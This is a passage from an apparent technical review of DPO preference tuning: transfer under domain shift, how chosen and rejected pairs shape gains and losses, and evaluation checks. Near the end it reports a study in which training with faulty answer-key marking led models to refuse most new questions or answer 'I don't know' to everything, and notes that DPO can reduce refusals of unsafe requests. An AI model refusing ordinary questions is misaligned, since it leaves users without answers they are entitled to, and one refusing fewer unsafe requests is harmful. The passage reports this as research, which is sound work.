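The implicit reward's lead in the last row shows that it does not always do worse after a domain shift, but that lead depends on the domains. When models trained on mathematics were tested on general chat and programming, both kinds of reward were barely better than guessing, at 50.5% and 51.7%.

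A model's ability to rank answers is also a poor guide to its ability to write them. In another experiment, the models had to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the same model could not write a single valid route. Testing whether DPO improves answers in a new domain therefore requires grading the answers the model writes.

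### From Reddit posts to news, and from engineering to cooking

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, outside the domains they were trained on. In one task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the other, they learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineering questions and then answered questions from a cooking forum.

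The team compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), PPO, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the infertility study. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, ORPO adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss, and PPO and GRPO sample new answers during training. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with a reference, either a human summary or the forum answer that readers had preferred. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

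The DPO labels in the published table may be swapped, because the row order is inconsistent. The version without SFT comes first for KTO and ORPO but second for DPO. For Llama on news, the row labelled DPO after SFT has a win rate of 58.1%, and the row labelled DPO without SFT has 38.3%. SFT on Reddit posts alone scored 36.1%. DPO after SFT therefore added 22 points on news if the labels are right, but only about two if they were swapped.

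The labels are probably right. In the paper's discussion, the standard result for DPO on Reddit data is the higher-scoring row, and the paper defines the standard set-up as SFT followed by preference training. This is not conclusive, because the KTO result in the same passage comes from the row without SFT. But the printed labels also give a more plausible pattern, in which DPO added about 22 points on news whether it started from the untrained model (16.0%) or the SFT model. If the labels were swapped, DPO would have scored 20 points lower on news when it started from the SFT model, although SFT alone raised the score by 20. KTO did better on news with SFT first, as DPO did under the printed labels, but ORPO did worse with SFT first, so some doubt remains.

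If the printed labels are correct, these are the win rates when both training stages used only the original domain. The changes are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Reddit summaries | 45.0% | 59.6% | 89.9% | +30.3 |
| Llama, news summaries | 16.0% | 36.1% | 58.1% | +22.0 |
| Olmo, Reddit summaries | 41.8% | 43.1% | 40.7% | −2.4 |
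| Olmo, news summaries | 39.1% | 39.0% | 41.7% | +2.7 |
| Llama, engineering answers | 54.6% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 0.0 |
| Llama, cooking answers | 61.4% | 60.1% | 61.5% | +1.4 |
| Olmo, engineering answers | 60.7% | 61.3% | 60.3% | −1.1 |
| Olmo, cooking answers | 57.3% | 64.4% | 57.5% | −6.8 |

### Why a wider gap can accompany a gain

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO does very well in the training domain but transfers poorly, because Llama's win rate was 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit. This difference is the generalisation gap. After SFT alone, it was 23.5 points. The gap changes by

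gain in the training domain − gain in the new domain,

which here is 30.3 − 22.0, or 8.3 points. It widened even though DPO made the news summaries much better, because the Reddit summaries improved even more.

Ranking methods by their gap can therefore mislead a team that only cares about the new domain. PPO, GRPO and DPO had almost the same win rates on news (59.7%, 58.8% and 58.1%), but PPO's gap of −15.4 points and GRPO's of 3.8 make both look far better than DPO. PPO's gap was negative partly because its win rate on Reddit posts was only 44.3%, well below that of SFT alone.

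The gap also depends on the reference answers. If the human summaries of news are harder to beat than those of Reddit posts, a model equally good at summarising both will have a lower win rate on news. Llama had a gap of 29 points before any training on Reddit summaries. Comparing the model's scores in the new domain before and after DPO avoids both problems.

### Two models, two tasks

DPO gave Llama a large gain on news but hardly changed Olmo's summaries in either domain. Olmo's result is weak evidence about transfer, because DPO produced no gain on Reddit posts that could have carried over to news.

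The same is true of the forum questions. Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain, since the gaps were small. But DPO did not improve either model's engineering answers, so a small gap shows only that the win rates in the two domains were similar. SFT raised the win rate of Olmo's cooking answers from 57.3% to 64.4%, but DPO on engineering pairs lowered it to 57.5%. When the SFT data included cooking answers, the win rate also fell, from 66–67% before DPO to 57–58% after it.

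Each version of a model had one training run with fixed random seeds, and the paper gives no margins of error. A difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Llama's gain of 22 points on news is too large to dismiss as chance, but longer summaries could account for some of it, because the win rates are not adjusted for length.

### What data from the new domain adds

A team may have example answers from the new domain but no preference pairs. To test whether such examples help, Karouzos and colleagues added human-written news summaries to the SFT stage but still ran DPO only on Reddit pairs. Each cell shows the win rate before and after DPO.

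| SFT data | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Olmo, Reddit | Olmo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and news mixed | 61.6% → 87.7% | 57.3% → 68.5% | 41.5% → 87.8% | 40.4% → 66.9% |
| News only | 66.2% → 67.8% | 54.9% → 56.8% | 39.6% → 91.0% | 38.2% → 60.4% |
| News, then Reddit | 67.2% → 91.9% | 56.4% → 65.6% | | |

After SFT on the mixture, DPO on Reddit pairs raised both models' news scores, by 11 points for Llama and 27 for Olmo. This is the study's best evidence that a preference learned in one domain can improve answers in another. The approach is also practical for teams, since example answers are often easier to find than expert comparisons.

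The rest of the table is harder to explain. After SFT on news only, DPO barely changed Llama's summaries in either domain, but it raised Olmo's Reddit score by 51 points. After SFT on Reddit only, DPO produced large gains for Llama and almost none for Olmo. Both models were trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Until someone repeats these runs with other seeds, a team should be wary of copying the order of stages that worked for one model when training another.

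Karouzos and colleagues also created synthetic preference pairs for the new domain. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the chosen answers, and the existing human answers became the rejected ones. Here, both training stages used the synthetic data.

| New-domain test | SFT on synthetic answers | SFT, then DPO on synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, news summaries | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo, news summaries | 70.5% | 72.3% |
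| Llama, cooking answers | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Olmo, cooking answers | 66.7% | 65.3% |

With the full data, Llama's highest news score came from SFT on the larger model's answers, and adding DPO lowered it by almost five points. DPO helped only in Olmo's news summaries, by less than two points. These results fit the earlier finding that imitation can be enough when the chosen answers are much better than the model's own. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well for Llama's news summaries, with scores of 83.7% after SFT and 77.1% after DPO.

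The synthetic data also suits the test unusually well, because every pair marks the larger model's answer as better than a human one, and the judge then compares the trained model's answer with a human one. For summaries, the model could win by copying features of the larger model's writing that GPT-5-nano happens to rate highly. The high win rates do not show that people would prefer these summaries, and the study did not include a large human evaluation.

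### A narrower range of answers

Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had different versions of Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They turned each summary into a vector representing its meaning and calculated 1 minus the average cosine similarity between summaries of the same article, so a score of 0 means all 16 summaries have the same meaning.

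| Training data | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit in both stages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news for SFT, Reddit for preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news data in both stages | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

DPO on Reddit pairs roughly halved the variety of the news summaries. With synthetic data, SFT had already removed nearly all of the variety before DPO was applied. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had copied fixed templates from the larger one.

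They also conclude that reinforcement learning preserves variety better than DPO. GRPO did, but PPO left slightly less variety than DPO when both stages used Reddit data. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that SFT and reinforcement learning both made a model's solutions less varied, with reinforcement learning reducing variety more. The reinforcement learning model also left more problems unsolved after repeated attempts.

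*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the way DPO sharpens a model's probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two words, and people prefer the first by 60% to 40%. At a beta of 0.1, the setting in Karouzos and colleagues' study, DPO's ideal solution raises the ratio of those shares to the tenth power. If training ran to that limit, the model would use the first word 98% of the time.

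Less variety does not make the summaries more accurate, since all 16 could leave out the same important fact.

### What an automatic judge can miss

One cooking question in Karouzos and colleagues' study was whether chopped celery, carrots and onions placed under a roasting turkey flavour the meat or stop the dripping fat from smoking. The untrained Llama model's answer was that they flavour the gravy. After SFT and DPO on engineering questions, the model's answer explained how the vegetables stop the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. This answer treated the roast as a problem of managing heat and fat and did not mention gravy.

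The judge counted such answers as helpful because they gave clear, logical reasons. A cook might find the answer incomplete or odd, but not false. This is only one example, but Karouzos and colleagues report that models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions this way.

A model's win rate can therefore stay stable in a new domain even if its answers follow the wrong standard for that domain. A model trained on a pharmacist's preferences might answer a frightened patient with an accurate list of drug interactions. An automatic judge that rewards clear explanations could score that answer highly, but a counsellor would want the model to respond to the fear first.

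### A new answer format

DPO has also outperformed SFT when the change was much smaller and only the required format was new. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The training format put the reasoning and the final answer between separate pairs of tags. In each preference pair, both responses reached the right answer, but the rejected one broke the format, for instance by leaving out some of the tags.

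The team compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, using the same number of examples. SFT learned the training format fastest but did poorly when the test required a different format. DPO learned more slowly and did better on the new format. A combination of the DPO and SFT losses had the best overall score, which Chen and colleagues calculated as

5 × G_in × G_out / (4 × G_in + G_out).

G_in is the gain over the untrained model in the training format, and G_out is the gain in a new format. The formula lowers the score of a model that has a large gain in only one format. Gains of 20 and 5 points give a score of 5.9, while gains of 10 and 10 give a score of 10.

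Changing the format is a very narrow shift, because the kind of problem and the standard for a correct answer can stay the same. In the warfarin example, it would mean asking for the same advice as a table instead of a letter. This is closer to testing on the related datasets where Admoni and colleagues' explanation scores held up than to moving from medicine to law. The experiment also started from a model that had not been through SFT, so it compares DPO and SFT as alternatives.

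The main results in *Metis-SPECS* are weaker evidence about DPO, because reinforcement learning came after it. The finished model scored 4.1 points higher than the original on a broad test of image questions, but an early version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 2.9 points higher.

### Does "SFT memorises, RL generalises" apply to DPO?

People sometimes cite a well-known result about reinforcement learning to support preference training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". After an initial stage of SFT, the model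 received either more SFT or PPO.

| Success under the new rules | Start | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO improved every score, while more SFT made all of them worse. DPO might not have done as well as PPO, because PPO trains on new answers that the model generates as it changes. In Chu and colleagues' study, a program scored each attempt, so training could correct bad habits that showed up in the model's answers. The program also gave feedback on failed attempts and let the model try again. Fixed preference pairs don't change as the model does, and training on them can make the model more likely to give bad answers that appear in no pair.

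Fresh samples alone would not remove this difference. According to Pan and colleagues' theorem, DPO behaves almost like SFT when the rejected answers are fresh but the chosen ones are fixed. Reinforcement learning can also reward good new answers, which makes them more likely.

Later work has challenged the claim about SFT itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers suspected that SFT models had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. To check, they told a model to write its moves as numbers but counted only the original words, "up", "down", "left" and "right", as correct. The model scored almost as well as in training, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was not following the new instruction.

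Varying the names of the moves across training examples largely fixed this. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles, and with both changes SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so the SFT models were partly learning from the results of reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT on different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it used one correct solution per problem, but about as well when it used the same number of attempts as reinforcement learning, about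 138,000 in total. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them still improved SFT's results on the other tasks. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contained useful intermediate steps. A model may therefore be able to learn from bad answers without contrasting them with good ones, although SFT here also used 39,000 correct attempts.

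Neither reply tested DPO, but both show that an SFT model can look weak in a new domain because its training data was too uniform or too small. Llama's gain from DPO on news may likewise reflect the limits of its SFT data. SFT on Reddit posts alone gave a win rate of 36.1%, while SFT on a mixture of Reddit posts and news gave 57.3%, almost as high as the 58.1% that DPO reached with Reddit data alone.

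## Which choices of pairs decide what is gained and what is lost?

The quality of the chosen answers largely decides how much DPO improves general chat, while the kind of failure in the rejected answers can decide which other abilities suffer. In one set of experiments, better chosen answers added seven to nine points to a chat score, but making the rejected answers worse added only about one. In a study of counselling, using one kind of bad reply as the rejected answer made two of three models more attentive to clients but made all three less persistent in pursuing the session's goal, while using the opposite kind changed little. Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of it relies on other models as judges.

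### Better chosen answers or a wider gap?

Teams often pair the best available answer with the worst. This both raises the quality of the chosen answer and widens the gap between the two answers, so a gain could come from either change. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues built six sets of pairs from UltraFeedback and used each to train the Tülu model from their comparison with SFT. A reward model scored the answers, and scores closer to zero were better.

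| Preference pairs | Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chosen answers, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen answers, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Slightly worse chosen answers, wide gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| The same chosen answers, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Poor chosen answers, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
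| Poorest chosen answers, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

In these comparisons, the quality of the chosen answers affected AlpacaEval scores more than the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. With a gap of about 3.5, training on the best chosen answers gave a score 8.7 points higher than training on poor ones. With a gap of about 1.4, improving the chosen answers added 7.1 points. When only the rejected answers changed, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The changes in quality and gap differed in size, but quality also had a larger effect per point of reward, adding 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval compared with less than 0.9 for the gap.

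All six sets still raised the model well above its starting score of 12.7. The contrast between two mediocre answers can therefore help, as with the strong–weak pairs used for Olmo 3, but better chosen answers help much more.

DPO's ideal solution may explain why making bad answers worse has so little effect. Suppose a wrong answer makes up 1% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At a beta of 1, DPO would cut that answer's weight to a twentieth of what it was. If the answer made up 40% of the rejected ones, its weight would fall to a fortieth, but the model would already rarely give it at a twentieth.

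Poor chosen answers can also damage other abilities. In a second experiment, on prompts from Open Assistant, Pan and colleagues always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 72.3 when the chosen answer was the best one, and to 66.5 when it was the second-worst.

The benefit of on-policy answers also depended on the quality of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues made 10% or 20% of the data on-policy by sampling rejected answers from the model. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. With good chosen answers, the on-policy data also lowered the score for avoiding common falsehoods by about two points.

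### A counsellor who stops pushing

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) instead varied the kind of failure in the rejected answer in *Rolling With Resistance*. They studied motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure whether to change a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against change, a good counsellor acknowledges the client's view without arguing or dropping the subject. A counsellor can fail by confronting the client, for instance with warnings and unrequested advice, or by giving in and agreeing that no change is needed.

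The team took 452 moments of resistance from transcripts of counselling sessions and used 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing. No topic appeared in more than one of these groups. The chosen replies in every set of pairs came from the same pool of good replies. The rejected replies were confrontational in one set, capitulating in another, and a mixture in others. The team applied DPO to three instruction-tuned models without running SFT first.

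A judge model from a separate family compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. It picked which reply better kept to the session's goal (persistence) and which better respected the client's autonomy (attunement). In the table, 50% means no change, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Qwen3-8B | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
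| SFT on the good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO, rejecting both equally | 42% | 58% |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 40% | 61% |

Training on pairs in which the rejected reply was confrontational made the model more attuned to clients but less persistent. In one test, a client said that he drank five or six beers over a whole evening, not in a row. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. After DPO, the model called this "a good point" and did not pursue the concern.

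All three models lost persistence in each of the nine training runs. The gain in attunement was less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55%, but Qwen2.5-7B reached only 51%, which is not a clear gain.

Rejecting capitulation changed neither quality on Qwen3, probably because there was little capitulation to remove. In replies sampled before training, the model capitulated 8.5% of the time, compared with 35% for confronting the client. The other two models provide weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues found only 20 and 47 suitable pairs for them. On Llama, rejecting capitulation seems to have reduced persistence slightly, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

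SFT on the good replies reduced persistence without improving attunement. This complicates the explanation that punishing confrontation caused the loss, because SFT lost at least as much persistence without any rejected replies. Within DPO, however, the kind of failure in the rejected replies did matter, since Qwen3 lost no persistence when DPO paired the same pool of good replies with capitulating ones.

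Adding one sentence to the prompt improved attunement far more than DPO did, with no statistically significant loss of persistence. A team with this goal should try the prompt first.

The changes were also subtle. Qwen3's average persistence score was 2.92 on a scale from 0 to 3 both before and after training, and the loss appeared only in side-by-side comparisons. Three people with counselling training checked a sample of 50 comparisons. Their majority verdict, where there was one, matched the judge's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. All the tests covered single replies, whereas in a full session a counsellor might concede a point and return to it later.

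### How bad an answer is, and in what way

The two studies are compatible because Pan and colleagues varied how bad the rejected answer was, whereas Chen and colleagues varied in what way it was bad. Suppose a good counselling reply scores 3 for persistence and 3 for attunement, a confrontational reply scores 3 and 0, and a capitulating reply scores 0 and 3. Both bad replies are three points worse than the good one, so a single quality score would not distinguish them. But the confrontational reply differs from the good one only in attunement, and the capitulating reply only in persistence. Raising the confrontational reply's attunement from 0 to 1 would narrow the gap, but the pair would still differ only in attunement.

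General preference data such as UltraFeedback probably contains many kinds of bad answer, so making those answers worse overall may have more effect on how strongly the model learns than on what it learns. Pan and colleagues also relied on broad tests, which could easily miss a trade-off between two qualities as specific as persistence and attunement.

Training on preference pairs can change a quality even when both replies in a pair score the same for it. In one of the confrontation pairs, both replies scored 3 for persistence. The chosen reply asked what felt most important to the client, and the rejected one told the client to set a date for quitting. Training on such pairs still reduced persistence, probably because the phrases that push a client also keep the conversation on the subject. After DPO, the share of Qwen3's replies containing directive phrases such as "you should" fell from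 31% to 22%.

Some teams now deliberately choose the faults in rejected answers. For *SALUTE* (2026), a project that adapts models to military questions, a model writes rejected answers with one of four assigned faults: leaving out key points, being too general, making unsupported claims, or confusing roles and procedures. The instructions also require each rejected answer to be 60% to 120% as long as the good one, so that length does little to distinguish them. Training against only one fault could make another more common. For example, a model that learns to avoid general answers might start adding unsupported detail.

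### Learning from the model's own failures

Chen and colleagues report that DPO changed their models' replies only when the rejected replies included the models' own mistakes. When another model had written all the rejected replies on request, the trained model learned to rank good replies above bad ones, but its own replies hardly changed. This makes sense if the model seldom wrote such bad replies before DPO. However, the weak result comes from a pilot run that also made one pass over the data instead of three and used half the learning rate, so the source of the rejected replies may not have been the main reason for it.

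In a larger example, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. After SFT, the models sometimes repeated the same words until they reached the length limit.

The team collected transcriptions of 23,726 pages from four SFT models and added the reference text for each page. A large model scored all five versions of each page. The team kept 49,170 of the possible pairs, using looping transcriptions as rejected answers wherever possible. The table shows the results on 496 test pages. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text matches the original.

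| Model | Looping pages, SFT | Looping pages, SFT then DPO | Quality, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.13% (80 pages) | 4.03% (20) | 0.640 → 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.23% (16) | 1.41% (7) | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 1.61% (8) | 0.20% (1) | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.61% (8) | 1.01% (5) | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| olmOCR-2 7B | 1.01% (5) | 0.40% or 0.60% (2 or 3) | 0.928 → 0.927 |

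The last row has two figures because two tables in the paper disagree. Loops became rarer in all five models after DPO, but only Gemma's drop involves enough pages to be beyond doubt. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DPO also made the transcriptions noticeably less accurate. More SFT might also have reduced the looping, since the first SFT stage did so in four of the five models. Cardoso and colleagues did not report a run with continued SFT.

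The rejected transcriptions did not have to come from the model being trained. Only four models supplied them, so at least one of the five was trained on rejected transcriptions that all came from other models. The models did share the same type of failure.

Building pairs from a model's own answers has two difficulties. The first is that the model has to succeed on some attempts and fail on others for the same question. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that judges whether an action on a computer screen worked. The team sampled five judgements for each of 880 training examples and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, which left only 559 pairs. The second difficulty is that a correct judgement could come with a faulty explanation, which DPO would then reinforce too.

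The other difficulty is that the model's own answer may be right. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested ordinary DPO on three models that had first been trained on new factual material, with each model's own responses as the rejected answers. All three scored lower after DPO than before it. Qwen3's score fell by 0.359, and only 13% of its rejected answers were factually wrong. Gemma 4's score fell by 0.011, and 73% of its rejected answers were wrong. In the warfarin example, rejecting everything the model writes would also mean rejecting its sound advice whenever the pharmacist worded it differently.

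The pairs also reflect how often each failure occurs. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), the rejected answers were frustrated replies that a Gemma model gave to users who kept turning down its solutions to an impossible puzzle. Of 280 such replies, 185 had a frustration score of 3 and only nine had a score of 6. A team that most wants to prevent a rare, severe failure may have to search for examples of it.

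### Beta, an SFT term and closely matched pairs

A smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference model, which can increase both what it gains and what it loses. Chen and colleagues tested several betas with the same random seed, using pairs in which the rejected response was confrontational. At a beta of 0.5 or 0.3, Qwen3 scored 38% for persistence and 61% for attunement. At 0.05, persistence fell to 26% and attunement rose to 73%. A team that chose beta by attunement alone would have picked the setting with the lowest persistence.

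Choosing beta by the loss on held-out pairs is a sensible way to tune DPO, but that loss gives little information about abilities that the pairs do not test. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, where they tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 and kept the one with the lower loss.

Yuan and colleagues also added an SFT term on the chosen answers, a common remedy for likelihood displacement. The combined loss is

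DPO loss + λ × SFT loss on the chosen answer,

where λ is the weight of the added term. They trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and then tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the preference stage. At 0.5, the two parts of the loss were about equal when training began. The best weight was 0.03, which makes the SFT part only about 6% as large as the DPO part at the start.

This raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.3% to 26.1%, but its ordinary win rate stayed at 21.9%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the weight using the same test. DPO's updates can weaken too early on difficult pairs, where the reference model favours the rejected answer. Treating the reference as neutral on those pairs helped more, raising the length-controlled win rate to 28.8% and the ordinary win rate to 28.5%. If a pair is mislabelled, though, this change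 makes the model learn the mistake more strongly.

Closely matched pairs may suit SFT better than DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO worked less well on pairs whose two answers had similar ratings. They therefore ran DPO on the pairs with clear differences, starting with the easiest. They then used SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest differences, out of about 61,000.

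| Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO, then SFT on 7,387 closest pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| DPO, then SFT on 18,653 closest pairs | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| DPO, then SFT on 30,653 closest pairs | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The cut-off matters a lot. When half of the pairs were moved to SFT, almost all of DPO's gain disappeared. Even the best version scored below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another test of chat quality. The method also changed the order of training, so the improvement did not come only from SFT on the closest pairs.

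*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues instead that pairs with smaller gaps are more informative, because easy pairs soon lose almost all their weight in the DPO update. This argument holds only if the label is right, and two answers with nearly equal ratings are easy to mislabel. Pang and colleagues also did not hold the quality of the chosen answers fixed when they compared easy and difficult pairs. When Pan and colleagues held it fixed, narrowing the gap lowered performance by only about a point.

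Sorting pairs by the difference in their ratings can miss pairs with similar wording, where likelihood displacement is a risk. For example, the pharmacist's two answers about warfarin are worded much alike but should have very different ratings, so this method would class the pair as easy.

### What to measure besides the target

Early preference work showed that an overall preference can hide problems. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model on answers from outside models such as GPT-4 and Llama. When it judged pairs written by their own SFT model, it agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that models trained on general preference data did much better against the SFT model on some types of task than on others. They then sorted the pairs by task and gave each type its own criteria,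 such as truthfulness for factual questions and empathy for chat.

Evaluations should report a score for each general ability as well as the average, because the average can hide a loss. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on six standard tests before and after DPO. The average rose for three models and barely changed for the fourth, but school mathematics scores fell for three of the four. For the model built on Mistral 7B with SFT, the average rose from 52.4 to 55.0 while the mathematics score fell from 34.6 to 31.5.

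Answer length is worth checking in both the pairs and the results. In Kutalev and Markoff's data, the better answer was also the longer one in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. On summaries by their own model, the preference model agreed with people 72% of the time when the better summary was longer but only 34% of the time when it was shorter, apparently because it had learned to favour length. Pairs can also favour shorter answers. In one dataset used for *Style-Debiased DPO*, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, so a model could lower its loss just by writing less.

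Refusals can change even when no pair is about refusing. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on factual questions, using either a model or an answer key to decide which answers were right. On one dataset, marking with the answer key wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because their wording did not match. After training with this marking, a Llama model declined to answer 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. The effect may be weaker with DPO, but mislabelled pairs would also penalise correct answers. DPO can also make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, so a team should count refusals on both unsafe requests and ordinary questions.

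The test should include questions that check for the opposite of the penalised failure. If the pharmacist keeps rejecting answers that delay a clotting test, the model may begin to recommend urgent tests for patients who don't need them. This would show up in its answers about harmless drug combinations but not in those about dangerous ones. The test should also compare the new model's answers side by side with the SFT model's, because separate scores near the top of a scale can hide a loss, as they did for persistence in the counselling study.
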